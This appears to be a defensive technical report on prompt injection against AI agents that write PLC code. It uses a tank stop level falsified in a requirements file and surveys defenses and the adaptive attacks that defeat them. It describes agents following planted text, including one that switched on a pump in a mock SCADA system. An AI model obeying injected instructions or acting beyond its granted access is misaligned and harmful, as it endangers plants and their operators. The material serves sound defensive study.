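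Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, applied this method to programs with planted malicious logic. Their checker found all 30 malicious programs in one public collection. It proved 29 of the 30 harmless versions safe and reached no verdict on the other. In a second collection, based on a water treatment plant, it found 149 of 150. In a later version of that collection with harder arithmetic, it often ran out of time and found only 73 of 150.

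The unmodified checker could not have distinguished the malicious programs in the first collection from the harmless ones, because it skipped the part of each program that contained the planted logic. A proof therefore covers only the parts of a program that the checker includes in its model.

All the planted faults in these two collections made the program hang. A checker can detect a hang at any plant using the general property that every scan must finish. A wrong stop level does not make the program hang, so detecting it requires a property specific to this tank. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect malicious logic that neither hangs nor violates a stated property. They also assume that the attacker cannot alter the properties, but this assumption fails if someone writes the properties from a requirements file that the attacker has changed.

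### A system that combines the checks

*SemaPLC* describes an agent system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. The agent must pass several checks before it can finish a task. It writes the code and reviews it against the requirement, using a checklist that the system's developers wrote. It then compiles the program and runs a test copy with forced inputs. The software around the agent, not the agent, decides whether the work is complete. This software counts a reported pass only if the log of tool calls confirms it, and it allows two repairs per check. After any edit, the agent must repeat every check.

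These rules should prevent planted text from making the agent alter a program after it has passed or falsely report that the tests succeeded. But they do nothing about a wrong number that was there from the start.

The researchers tested the system with seven models on two sets of tasks.

| | Stand-alone tasks | Project tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 117 | 65 |
| Origin | The benchmark of an earlier system, Agents4PLC | Narratives for ten industrial plants, from *Spec2Control* |
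| How they judged the code | Model checking against 607 properties in total | Comparison with a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios |
| Average result | 72.6% verified-pass rate | Dynamic score of 52.2 out of 100 |
| Best competing system, average | 63.9% | 31.4 |
| SemaPLC with GPT-5.5 | 82.1% | 65.4 |

A program needs to satisfy only 80 percent of its properties to earn a "verified pass." The tasks have about five properties each, so a program could pass while violating one, and that one might be the stop level. The measure is stricter in another way, because a property counts as failed if the checker reaches no verdict. In a separate analysis, the checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs that contained on-delay timers. The tank's high-level alarm, which waits five seconds, would probably have received no verdict either.

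The dynamic score is the average share of outputs that matched the reference program throughout a scenario, counting programs that did not run as zero, so it does not mean that about half the programs were correct. The score excludes outputs whose names identify them as alarms or faults, which are among the most important for safety.

The researchers added the checks one at a time with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its dynamic score rose from 23.1 with no checks to 43.7 with the review and compilation, and to 54.1 once live tests were added. Even with live tests, 24.4 percent of the compared values were wrong. Most of these errors occurred when an input went beyond its limits, as the tank's level would, although that may be partly because there were many such scenarios.

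Chen and colleagues reran the system on their own 301 tasks with GPT-4o, an older model, and it produced 138 correct programs (46 percent). The system's own checks accepted 75 programs, six of which failed the scan-by-scan comparison. Acceptance was therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that a program was correct, and the checks accepted only half of the correct programs.

One project task, from a coking refinery, shows how much the live tests depend on the requirement. The program had to use a set point of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. A draft compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. When the agent forced a low flow, the test exposed the error and the agent corrected it. If someone had changed the 500 to 2,500 in the requirement beforehand, the faulty draft would have passed the same test.

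### Tests that inherit the wrong number

*SemaPLC* acknowledges that code and generated tests can share a misreading of the requirement. Chen and colleagues had a model write the tests in a separate context, which keeps the tests from being fitted to the code, but the code and tests still rely on the same requirement. If an altered file supplies a false requirement, both can be wrong in the same way even when the agent reads it correctly each time.

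Suppose the tank's pump is already running and the tests try three levels. The last column shows a safety property from a separate source.

| Level | Approved program, stops at 85 | Altered program, stops at 97 | Test based on the altered file | Independent property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Pump runs | Pump runs | Pump should run | Allows either |
| 90% | Pump stops | Pump runs | Pump should run | Pump must be off |
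| 98% | Pump stops | Pump stops | Pump should stop | Pump must be off |

The altered program passes all three tests, while the approved program fails the test at 90 percent. An agent that repaired code until its tests passed would therefore replace the safe limit with the dangerous one. More tests written from the same file would also enforce the wrong number.

The independent property could come from a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong in a process and what has to prevent it. If the analysis records that the tank overflows at 92 percent, an engineer can calculate the highest acceptable stop level without opening the requirements file:

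highest stop level = overflow level − (rate of rise × time the pump takes to stop) − sensor error

If the level rises by 0.5 percentage points per second, the pump takes 4 seconds to stop and the sensor can be wrong by 1 point, the result is 92 − 2 − 1 = 89 percent. These numbers are illustrative. The property is then that after every scan:

```
Level >= 89.0  implies  Pump = FALSE
```

The approved program satisfies this because it switches the pump off in any scan with a reading of 85 or more, whatever the pump was doing before. A model checker would find a two-scan counterexample for the altered program. In the first scan, the level is low and the pump starts. In the second, the level reads 89 and the pump is still running. The engineer can reject the program without knowing that anyone tampered with the file.

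The property also allows legitimate changes. If the owner really did raise the stop level from 85 to 87, the new program would still pass.

An ordinary test at 90 percent would also reject the altered program, without model checking, if its expected result came from the hazard analysis. A simulator that correctly modeled the overflow would reject it too, because the simulated level would never rise above 92 and a test that waited for the pump to stop at 97 would never pass. Each of these checks works because it uses information from outside the altered file.

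That information has to be stored where an attacker can't change it. An intruder could alter both the hazard analysis and the requirements if they are in the same shared folder, and planted text could lead the agent to weaken the properties if it can edit them. The safest arrangement is for a process engineer to maintain the properties where neither the agent nor the contractors can write. None of the PLC studies described here tested this defense against an altered requirement, so the case for it is based on reasoning about how the checks work.

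### What an independent property leaves uncovered

A property can detect only the hazard it describes. If an attacker raised the tank's start level to just below its stop level, the pump would switch on and off constantly and might wear out, but the overflow property would still hold. Engineers would need another property limiting how often the pump could start, and they would have to think of it in advance.

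People also write properties incorrectly. Before the *SemaPLC* experiments, PLC engineers found faulty checks, including some with wrong constants or contradictions, in 43 of the 117 stand-alone tasks. Those checks came from a published benchmark that other researchers had already used.

The figures behind a property can become outdated. Suppose the plant has installed a larger pump that raises the level by 1 percentage point per second. The highest acceptable stop level is now 92 − 4 − 1 = 87 percent, but the property still allows 89. A program that stops the pump at 88 would pass. If the sensor read 1 point too low, the pump would switch off at a true level of 89 and add another 4 points before stopping, overflowing the tank.

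A mathematical model of the plant introduces a similar risk. The checker that Dantas and colleagues used avoids it by letting every sensor take any value in any scan. This allows physically impossible behavior, such as the tank's level jumping from 10 to 89 percent in a few milliseconds, so some counterexamples may be false alarms. An engineer can remove these by restricting the model to realistic behavior. But if the restrictions wrongly keep the level below 89 percent, the checker will never examine the dangerous states and will approve any stop level.

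The property also refers to the sensor's reading, not the actual water level. If the sensor sticks at 60 percent, both the approved and the altered program will overflow the tank, and both proofs will still hold. Preventing this requires a separate high-level switch or another independent device.

### Requests that remove a safeguard

An altered requirement may be a reasonable request that contains no wrong numbers but leads a model to drop a safeguard. Li and colleagues tested feature requests of this kind on ordinary software, using 75 programming scenarios that covered 25 types of security flaw and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

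Requests for new features led to working but less secure code in 82 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model. Requests for qualities such as simplicity or speed did so in 56 to 61 percent, and requests that put flexibility ahead of security in 92 to 98 percent. These rates cover up to three rounds of attempts, each worded differently. For new features, one round was enough in about half the cases on average.

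The existing security tests missed many of the flaws. For Gemini 3 Flash, they missed 56 percent of the successful attacks that used requests for simplicity or speed, and 37 percent of those that used requests for new features. Li and colleagues found the missed flaws by having Gemini 3 Flash compare the new code with the secure original and write inputs that would reveal a difference.

In a control program, the lines that stop a pump when its level sensor fails might disappear in the same way. Tests based on the new request would probably not cover sensor failure. Checking the program against an independent property that the pump must be off during a sensor fault would catch the omission, as would comparing it with the previous program.

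An and colleagues altered a model by fine-tuning rather than injection and found that its malicious PLC code passed general quality checks, which is a further reason not to rely on those checks.

### Whether human reviewers notice

Even a reviewer who has the tank's correct stop level must notice the wrong one in the code, and there is little direct evidence on how often people notice such changes in control code. *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems* (Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer, 2017) describes a small exercise on a real PLC. Only two of the five teams counted found any of the planted logic, and only one found all of it, although some participants had little experience with ladder logic.

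There is more evidence from ordinary software, but it is less relevant. In the experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 40 percent of participants found one kind of simple security flaw in the code they reviewed. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) notes that many of those who missed a flaw found it once the researchers told them it was there. *Less is More* (2022) tested security instructions and checklists with 150 participants in four groups. Its results suggest that reviewers detect more flaws when asked to consider security.

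If reviewers of control code also missed 60 percent of such faults, one altered requirement would have about a 60 percent chance of passing review, not the 5 percent assumed earlier. The true figure could be higher or lower. An engineer who knows that the tank overflows at 92 percent would probably question a stop level of 97 percent immediately, but a contractor who has never seen the tank might not.

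How engineers present a change also affects whether reviewers catch a problem in it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that reviewers often cannot spot subtle logic errors, and that submitting unrelated changes together can hide a critical one. Agents make large submissions easier to produce. *SemaPLC* cites internal reports of a 45 percent average reduction in PLC development time and quotes an engineer whose team finished all the PLC code for an urgent customer project in one day. Someone still has to review that code, possibly under the same deadline.

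In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 62.5 percent of respondents had adopted deeper checks, such as running the code themselves, because AI-generated code can look clean and still be wrong. Both surveys rely on self-reports and do not measure how many faults the extra checks catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that formal research on how developers oversee agents is still lacking.

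Reviewers seem to do better when they know what to look for, so checking each safety-critical limit against an independent source should be more reliable than looking for anything suspicious.

Software could also point reviewers to changes in behavior. Dantas and colleagues propose, as future work, checking whether a new program produces the same outputs as a trusted earlier version in every scan. For the tank, this check would show that the two versions behave differently between 85 and 97 percent. The reviewer would then have to ask the plant's owner whether anyone had approved the change.

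## Treating retrieved content as data

Checks on finished code happen after planted text has already influenced the agent. Treating retrieved content as data is an earlier safeguard that limits what the text can influence. The rule cannot apply literally to a requirements file, because the engineer wants the agent to follow the file. A workable version lets the file determine what the agent builds, such as code that stops a pump at 85 percent, but not which tools the agent calls, where project data goes or which checks the agent skips.

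Some retrieved sentences are hard to classify as either data or instructions. A control narrative that names a supplier's function library specifies part of the product, but it also gives the agent a reason to download something. Under the rule, the agent could use the library if the engineer had already installed it. Otherwise, the engineer would decide whether to use it.

Some methods of enforcing the rule rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. Others restrict the agent's actions regardless of the model's output. All the tests described here used ordinary software. Many used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging that plants fixed attack texts in the data the agent reads. The adaptive tests matter more because fixed texts tend to understate the risk.

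### Marked boundaries and system instructions

The simplest method is to show the model where untrusted text begins and ends. In spotlighting, the agent software puts markers around the untrusted text or encodes it, and the system instructions tell the model not to obey any commands in that text. In sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both take little effort to add and require no change to the model.

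Spotlighting can look excellent against fixed attacks. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentVisor* that it cut the success rate of the most effective of seven attacks on AgentDojo from 45 to 0.3 percent. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 85 to 62.5 percent.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against an attacker with ample computing power. In one method, a program proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended agent and kept improving the best ones. As few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past spotlighting and sandwiching, but this search raised the rate above 95 percent for both. People in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. These worst-case results show that a determined attacker can break both defenses, but they don't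 measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

System instructions can also list forbidden behavior. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated such rules from known attacks and gave them to coding agents built on six models. With the rules, the agents carried out 43.6 percent of harmful requests, down from 67.4 percent. The requests came from the user rather than planted text, so these figures do not measure injection, but they show how often agents break rules they have just been given. The agents in the mock SCADA systems also acted against two written warnings.

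### Models trained to ignore embedded commands

A developer can also train the model to treat the two kinds of text differently. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main examples. StruQ splits the input into the user's query and outside data, then fine-tunes the model to respond only to the query. SecAlign uses preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows an instruction in the data.

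Neither StruQ nor Meta SecAlign withstood adaptive attacks. Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to treat retrieved content as data, followed 2 percent of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo but 96 percent of those that Nasr and colleagues found by searching. StruQ failed in every case they tried, usually because the planted text imitated the system's own instructions. The StruQ test only required the attacker to make the model produce a chosen phrase, which is easier than making an agent misuse a tool.

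A model trained to resist known attacks may not resist new ones. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) identifies this weakness in small, hand-written attack sets and describes training on a much wider, automatically generated range. Similar training may partly explain why some 2026 models resist injection much better, but it only makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions.

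It is also unclear what such a model should do with a control narrative. If the engineer's query is "implement this file", the model has to act on sentences in the data that are phrased as instructions. A few AgentDojo tasks require something similar, such as carrying out a to-do list from a web page, but none are in control engineering.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that examines retrieved text before the agent reads it. It blocks or removes whatever it classifies as an injection. Detectors are easy to add because they don't require retraining the agent's own model.

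*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five models with a weaker attacker than the one above. A language model wrote the planted text and revised it over six rounds, learning only how often each version had worked. On an agent using GPT-4o mini, the detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28 percent of the revised attacks succeeded. Against the filter DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6 to 33.4 percent. Nasr and colleagues, who had more computing power and access to the detectors' scores, reached success rates of 71 percent against PIGuard and over 90 percent against three other detectors.

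Detectors also remove text the agent needs. In the AutoDojo tests, PIGuard and a detector from Protect AI cut the agent's completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. The problem would probably be worse in control engineering, because a requirements file consists of instructions. A detector strict enough to catch a planted command might also remove the requirement for a real interlock.

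The risk also depends on how much of the task the user leaves to the file. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the request specified everything, left details such as an amount to a file, or left the choice of action to the file as well. With PIGuard as the detector and GPT-4o mini as the model, the revised attacks succeeded in 17.3 percent of fully specified tasks and 54.2 percent of those that left the action open. In the open tasks, the attacker could write the planted text as ordinary project data, so the detector had nothing to recognize. A request to implement a control narrative belongs to the middle group, because it specifies the action but leaves nearly every detail to the file.

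This comparison covers different tasks, so it does not prove that rewording a request would help. Rewording made little difference in Liu and colleagues' tests of rules files.

A checker can screen tool calls without reading the attacker's text. In AgentVisor, a second model examines each proposed tool call alongside the user's request and a short record of earlier steps, but not the retrieved documents. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as a recipient match the request. Ying and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.65 percent and a loss of 1.45 percent in completed tasks, but they did not test adaptive attacks. The design also leaves a gap because the agent can revise its call once after an objection, and the software executes the revised call without checking it again.

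Ordinary code can enforce an exact rule more reliably than a model can. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter in the application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter could keep a known PLC password out of an agent's answer, but it would have more trouble catching an interlock diagram that the model had described in its own words.

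### Limits that hold whatever the model believes

The strongest designs assume that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs and argue for them with case studies, but do not measure attack rates.

One approach is the fixed plan described earlier, which stops planted text from adding tool calls but not from changing the fill program. This design is harder to apply to coding agents because they revise their work after errors. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi et al., 2026) studies agents that write a whole program of tool calls and rewrite it when it fails. The agent relies on error messages when it rewrites the program, so an attacker who controls a message could use it to change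 the plan. To keep the plan fixed, engineers would have to include the repair loop in it, for example by allowing up to five edits to one named file and a compilation after each.

Another approach uses two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model calls the tools. The privileged model never receives the text, only a placeholder for the quarantined model's output. Ordinary software inserts the real value when a tool runs.

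CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, combines this separation with a record of where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a small program. Simplified, the one for the tank might be:

```
text  = read_file("tank_requirements.pdf")
limit = quarantined_model("Find the stop level in percent", text)
write_program("tank_fill", stop_level = limit)
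```

The privileged model writes these lines before anything opens the file, so text in the file cannot add a fourth line. As the program runs, an interpreter labels each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor system, the labels record the value's sources and who may read it. `limit` inherits the label of the PDF, and the interpreter checks a policy before running the last line. The policy might block sending the value outside the company, or block a stop level that comes from an unapproved document.

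Planted text can still change the value of `limit` and, if the plan contains a choice, influence which branch the program takes. If the plan skips the alarm test when the file describes no alarm, an attacker could cancel the test by deleting the paragraph about the alarm, without breaking the separation. Safety checks should therefore run unconditionally.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. These figures come from CaMeL's developers and are cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a security vendor. The developers also demonstrated two ways to leak data indirectly, one of them through error messages. *The LLMbda Calculus*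 (2026) reports further gaps. In the adaptive AutoDojo tests, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

Later work looks at systems in which agents delegate to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents separately with CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request, including the untrusted text, as instructions from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

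The multi-CaMeL defense sends instructions and data through separate channels and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks came from a benchmark and were not adapted to the defense. On a separate set of professional tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

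Other systems check tool calls without restructuring the agent. In Progent, a model writes permission rules for each task and ordinary code enforces them. When Narisetty and colleagues ran it with a small open model, attack success fell from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. A hand-written attack aimed at the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time, but that may be because the attack was weak. The share of tasks completed fell from 45 to 27 percent. Ma and colleagues, using GPT-4o mini and a stronger attacker, measured an attack success rate of 7.7 percent with Progent, compared with 52.4 percent for an undefended agent.

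They also tested ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it came from the user. That works for a payment's recipient, but in the tank example it would reject the correct 85 along with the false 97, because both come from the file. A control project needs a policy that distinguishes between documents.

### An extraction step for the tank project

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider how to protect a coding agent from outside documentation. In their safest design, the coding agent sees only a description of the documentation, which a quarantined model writes in a strict format that, for example, limits method names to 30 characters. This design suits the tank project, although the adaptation below is untested.

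1. A model without tools reads the requirements file and fills in a fixed form.
2. An ordinary program checks the form. It rejects unknown signal names, wrong units, numbers outside the sensor's range and a start level above the stop level.
3. The program compares the form with the last approved version, and an engineer approves or rejects each difference.
4. The coding agent starts only after that approval. It receives the approved form, which it cannot edit, and never opens the requirements file.

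The form for one limit might look like this after someone has changed the 85 in the file to 97:

| Field | What the form allows | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A name from the approved tag list | `Level` |
| Unit | One of the listed units | percent |
| Condition | Above or below | above |
| Limit | A number | 97.0 |
| Action | Start, stop or alarm, with a listed device | stop `Pump` |
| On sensor fault | Stop, hold or alarm | stop |
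| Source | Document, revision and page | revision D, page 12 |

The format for data extracted from retrieved content has no field that can hold a sentence, so it cannot carry a hidden request to send the signal list elsewhere. Software can enforce this format while the model generates its answer. Choosing names from a closed list is safer than limiting their length, because a short name can still contain a few misleading words. Interlocks also need a fixed form, such as "Stop `Pump` when `Level` has a fault". A free-text field for remarks would let hidden instructions through again.

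The fixed form also prevents the failure in the job-applicant experiment, because a number and a few menu choices cannot contain an instruction. If the extracting model instead wrote a summary for the coding agent, an instruction could remain in the summary and look like part of the engineer's request.

The design does not cover the existing program, library documentation and compiler errors, which the coding agent also reads. Engineers could strip the comments from old code before the agent reads it, and pass on only the codes and line numbers from compiler errors. They would also have to block the agent's access to web search and the original project folder, or it might find the requirements file anyway.

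### A well-formed number can still be false

The altered limit passes the first two steps because it has the right type and unit and lies within the sensor's range of 0 to 100 percent. A check against an independent upper bound, such as the 89 percent calculated earlier from the hazard analysis, would reject it. Without such a bound, the engineer's approval is the only protection.

The engineer at least has a much easier job. A revised narrative may run to hundreds of pages, while the comparison might contain a single line:

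```
Level, stop Pump:   85.0  ->  97.0   (revision D, page 12)
```

An engineer unfamiliar with the tank might still assume that the owner wanted more storage. The comparison also helps less on a new project, where there is no approved version to compare against, so an engineer has to check each safety-critical limit.

The quarantined model cannot call tools, but planted text can still make it return a false value, even when the visible requirement is right. For example, page 12 might visibly state 85 percent while hidden text leads the model to report 97. The engineer can use the source field to look up the page and notice the mismatch. Running the extraction on an image of the printed page might also help, because most text invisible to a person would disappear.

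Omissions are harder to notice. The comparison lists a deletion if the model leaves out an interlock that the previous version contained, but it shows nothing if the missing interlock is new in this revision. A partial remedy is to number the requirements in the source document and have the program reject any form that does not account for every number.

### Establishing where a requirement came from

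None of the methods so far can determine whether the plant's owner chose 97 as the limit. Answering that requires the value's provenance, meaning where it came from and who had authority over it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that an agent's safety depends on what influenced an action as well as on the action's content. In the tank example, a limit of 97 could be an authorized change or sabotage.

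*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) specifies a way to track this. Each piece of content gets a tag for the channel it arrived through, the person or account responsible, and the device. Anything derived from several pieces carries all their tags:

tags(result) = tags(source 1) ∪ tags(source 2) ∪ …

The paper gives a specification and a proof but no measurements. For the tank, the rule is a reason to tag each field of the form separately. If the whole form shared one set of tags, a single signal description from an unsigned list would make all of it untrusted, and engineers would soon start overriding the warning.

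Tags are only as reliable as the process that assigns them. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most systems trust whatever the user types, so a paragraph that an engineer pastes from a contractor's email is wrongly labeled as trusted. One system also treats unlabeled content as trusted. For control work, the safer default is to treat it as untrusted.

Familiar engineering practices can supply the missing information. A digital signature binds a file to its signer's private key, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. Version control records each change and the account that made it. A named owner is responsible for a particular limit and can confirm it.

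| Practice | What it can establish about the 97 | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Whether anyone changed the file after the owner signed it | The owner signed a file that was already wrong, or someone stole the key |
| Version control | Which account changed 85 to 97, and when | The attacker used someone else's account, or the file arrived by email |
| Named owner | Whether the responsible engineer intended the change | The owner confirms it without checking |

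In the tank example, someone altered the file in a contractor's shared folder. If the plant's owner had signed the approved revision, a program could check the signature before extraction and refuse the altered file. This would stop the attack even if nobody noticed the number. But if the contractor signs, anyone who could alter the draft before it was signed could still get the 97 accepted. Whoever has authority over the limits should therefore sign the revision, after reviewing the limits in it.

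A named owner can catch problems that a signature check doesn't detect, provided the engineer contacts them through a separate channel rather than, for example, a phone number printed in the suspect document. Confirming every value would be slow, so a plant might require confirmation only for changes to limits that protect people or equipment.

### What the coding agent loses

One objection to strict separation is that it removes context the agent needs. A narrative might explain that the tank's contents foam during filling, which makes the level reading unreliable for a minute, but the form has no field for that. A coding agent working from the form alone could meet every listed limit and still write a poor program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this drawback in their own design, in which the agent loses all explanations and code examples.

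The AgentDyn benchmark gives the objection its strongest experimental support. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defense can score well there by preventing such changes. Li, Wen and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in shopping, code management and daily life that all require new planning and contain at least one genuine instruction in outside content. They used a fixed attack, and their results are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model.

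| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 9% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 2% |
| Protect AI detector | 0% | 1% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL has a perfect security score here only because the agent never accomplished anything. Meta SecAlign has the best balance in the table, but it followed 96 percent of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo.

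How far this applies to control engineering depends on the task. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault resembles the tasks in AgentDyn, because each finding determines what to look at next. Implementing revised limits is more predictable, because the engineer knows in advance that the agent will read the limits, edit one program, compile it and test it. A fixed plan should therefore hinder the agent much less.

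Engineers can also restore some of the context safely. They can expand the form to cover common needs, such as a delay before the program uses a reading. An engineer who has read about the foam can describe it in the request, making the statement the engineer's own. A separate assistant without tools could answer questions about the narrative, as long as its answers go to a person and not to the coding agent. The engineer would have to read those answers before pasting any of them into the next request.

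Some narratives will not fit any reasonable form, such as a long batch process whose steps depend on judgment about the product. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes research on how an agent might finish a task after a data restriction blocks its path, but this research does not yet offer a general solution. The coding agent therefore has to read such narratives as prose. Engineers should assume that the text can influence any line of the program, and rely on independent safety properties and on keeping the agent away from the running controller.

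## Withholding live control credentials

An agent that reads contractor documents may write faulty code, but it can change a running plant only if it has the authority to do so, which comes mainly from live control credentials. Withholding those credentials limits the damage even after planted text has redirected the model. Government agencies recommend most of the measures involved, but this is expert advice, and nobody has measured how many injection attacks it would prevent.

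### The argument from authority

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent that follows planted text can use any authority within its reach.
2. No available defense guarantees that an agent will never follow planted text.
3. A wrong change to live equipment can cause damage before anyone can reverse it.
4. The agent can do most of its useful work without authority over live equipment.

If all four hold, the agent should not be able to use any credential or session that allows changes to live equipment. Hiding passwords from the agent is not enough, because it can use a password it cannot see or a session that an engineer opened.

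The mock SCADA demonstration supports the first premise, since the user's "always accept" setting let planted text switch on the pump. Attacks by people support the third. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies, describes intruders who connected to real PLCs over the internet using the manufacturers' programming software. At one site they downloaded a project to the PLC that kept the existing logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Some of their changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without alerting operators. These attacks did not involve a hijacked agent, but one with the same software and network access could have made the same download.

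Recent test results are some evidence against the second premise. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on ordinary software, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, the attacks had been tuned to an older model, and ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent trials. If the test counts as 72 trials, zero successes are still compatible with a success rate of about 4 percent. The AI Now Institute's README attack, published that July, worked against Sonnet 5 in the same mode.

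The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. If commissioning a machine required an agent with live access, a plant might reasonably accept a small risk of injection.

### Effects on the three outcomes

Withholding credentials directly prevents only one of the three outcomes an attacker might seek, a command to live equipment. An agent can still read the hidden text and try to start the pump, but the attempt fails because the agent cannot connect or because the SCADA system or controller rejects the command.

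The false stop level of 97 percent can still reach the tank if an engineer downloads the program, but withholding live control credentials from the agent guarantees that a person handles the program first. An agent with download rights could skip the review and every other check that depends on an engineer.

The agent needs the project files to do its work, so those files could still leak. If engineers remove live passwords from them, a thief who obtains the files learns how the plant works but doesn't get the means to log in.

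### A separated download process

The arrangement below applies official advice and ordinary software practice to the tank project. It is untested against prompt injection.

1. An engineer copies the project to a development computer that has no network route to the plant, and removes controller passwords and saved connections from the copy.
2. The agent edits the copy. It reads either the requirements file or, preferably, the approved form that an engineer has already checked.
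3. The agent tests the program on a simulated controller.
4. The agent submits the change to a version control system. A service that the agent cannot alter signs the submission with a key that identifies the agent. This key cannot approve or download anything.
5. An engineer compares the change with the last approved version and runs the independent safety checks, including the one that requires the pump to be off at 89 percent. If the change passes, the engineer signs that exact version.
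6. At a separate workstation on the control network, an engineer verifies both signatures, compiles the program and backs up the PLC. The engineer then logs in with their own credentials, sets the controller's mode switch to allow programming, and downloads the program.
7. The engineer confirms that the PLC holds the approved version, returns the switch to the run position, logs out and makes another backup.

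The agent's signature shows where the change came from, and the engineer's signature ensures that the PLC receives the version the engineer approved. Neither signature makes the program safe, because if the engineer approves the 97, the rest of the process will deliver it to the controller unchanged.

Many plants already have something like steps 5 to 7. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (CISA and partners, 2026) describes a formal process called management of change. Specialists review each proposed change for its technical merit and its effects on safety, operations and maintenance. A manager then authorizes it, and engineers take a full backup before and after the change. An agent's changes can go through the same process as a contractor's.

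An attacker's best chance to get around the separation is the transfer to the second workstation. A project can contain helper scripts and libraries as well as control logic. If the second workstation ran a planted script, the attacker would gain a computer with live access, even though the agent never held a credential. Claroty's attack with a tampered PLC showed that opening a malicious project can be enough if the engineering software has a flaw. The transfer should contain only the program's source text where the software allows it. The second workstation should take its libraries from the plant's own approved store and should not run a coding agent.

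### Passwords, open sessions and network routes

CISA recommends keeping privileged passwords in a vault, a protected store that also makes them easier to change regularly. A vault protects against an injected agent only if the agent can't retrieve the password itself. If the vault releases the password to any program running under the engineer's account, the agent can get it too. The vault should require an action that only a person can take, such as pressing a button on a security key, before releasing a password.

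Operators in some plants share one privileged account, which CISA accepts as a reality of older equipment. An agent should never use that account. Its actions would look like an operator's in the logs, and revoking its access would mean changing the password that every operator uses.

Open sessions are easier to overlook because the agent never receives a password. Running the agent on a separate workstation keeps it away from any session that an engineer forgets to close. An open session on a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entry point for remote access to the plant, poses the same problem. Even if an engineer passes every login check, an agent that can control the engineer's screen could type into the open session.

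Withholding passwords is also not enough when the equipment doesn't require them. According to CISA, most operational technology (OT) networks operate without authentication or encryption. On such a network, any computer that can reach a controller may be able to command it, so a network route is effectively a credential. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* that both state-sponsored groups and opportunistic hacktivists target exposed connections. A firewall needs to block the agent's computer from the controllers, just as it would block an outside network.

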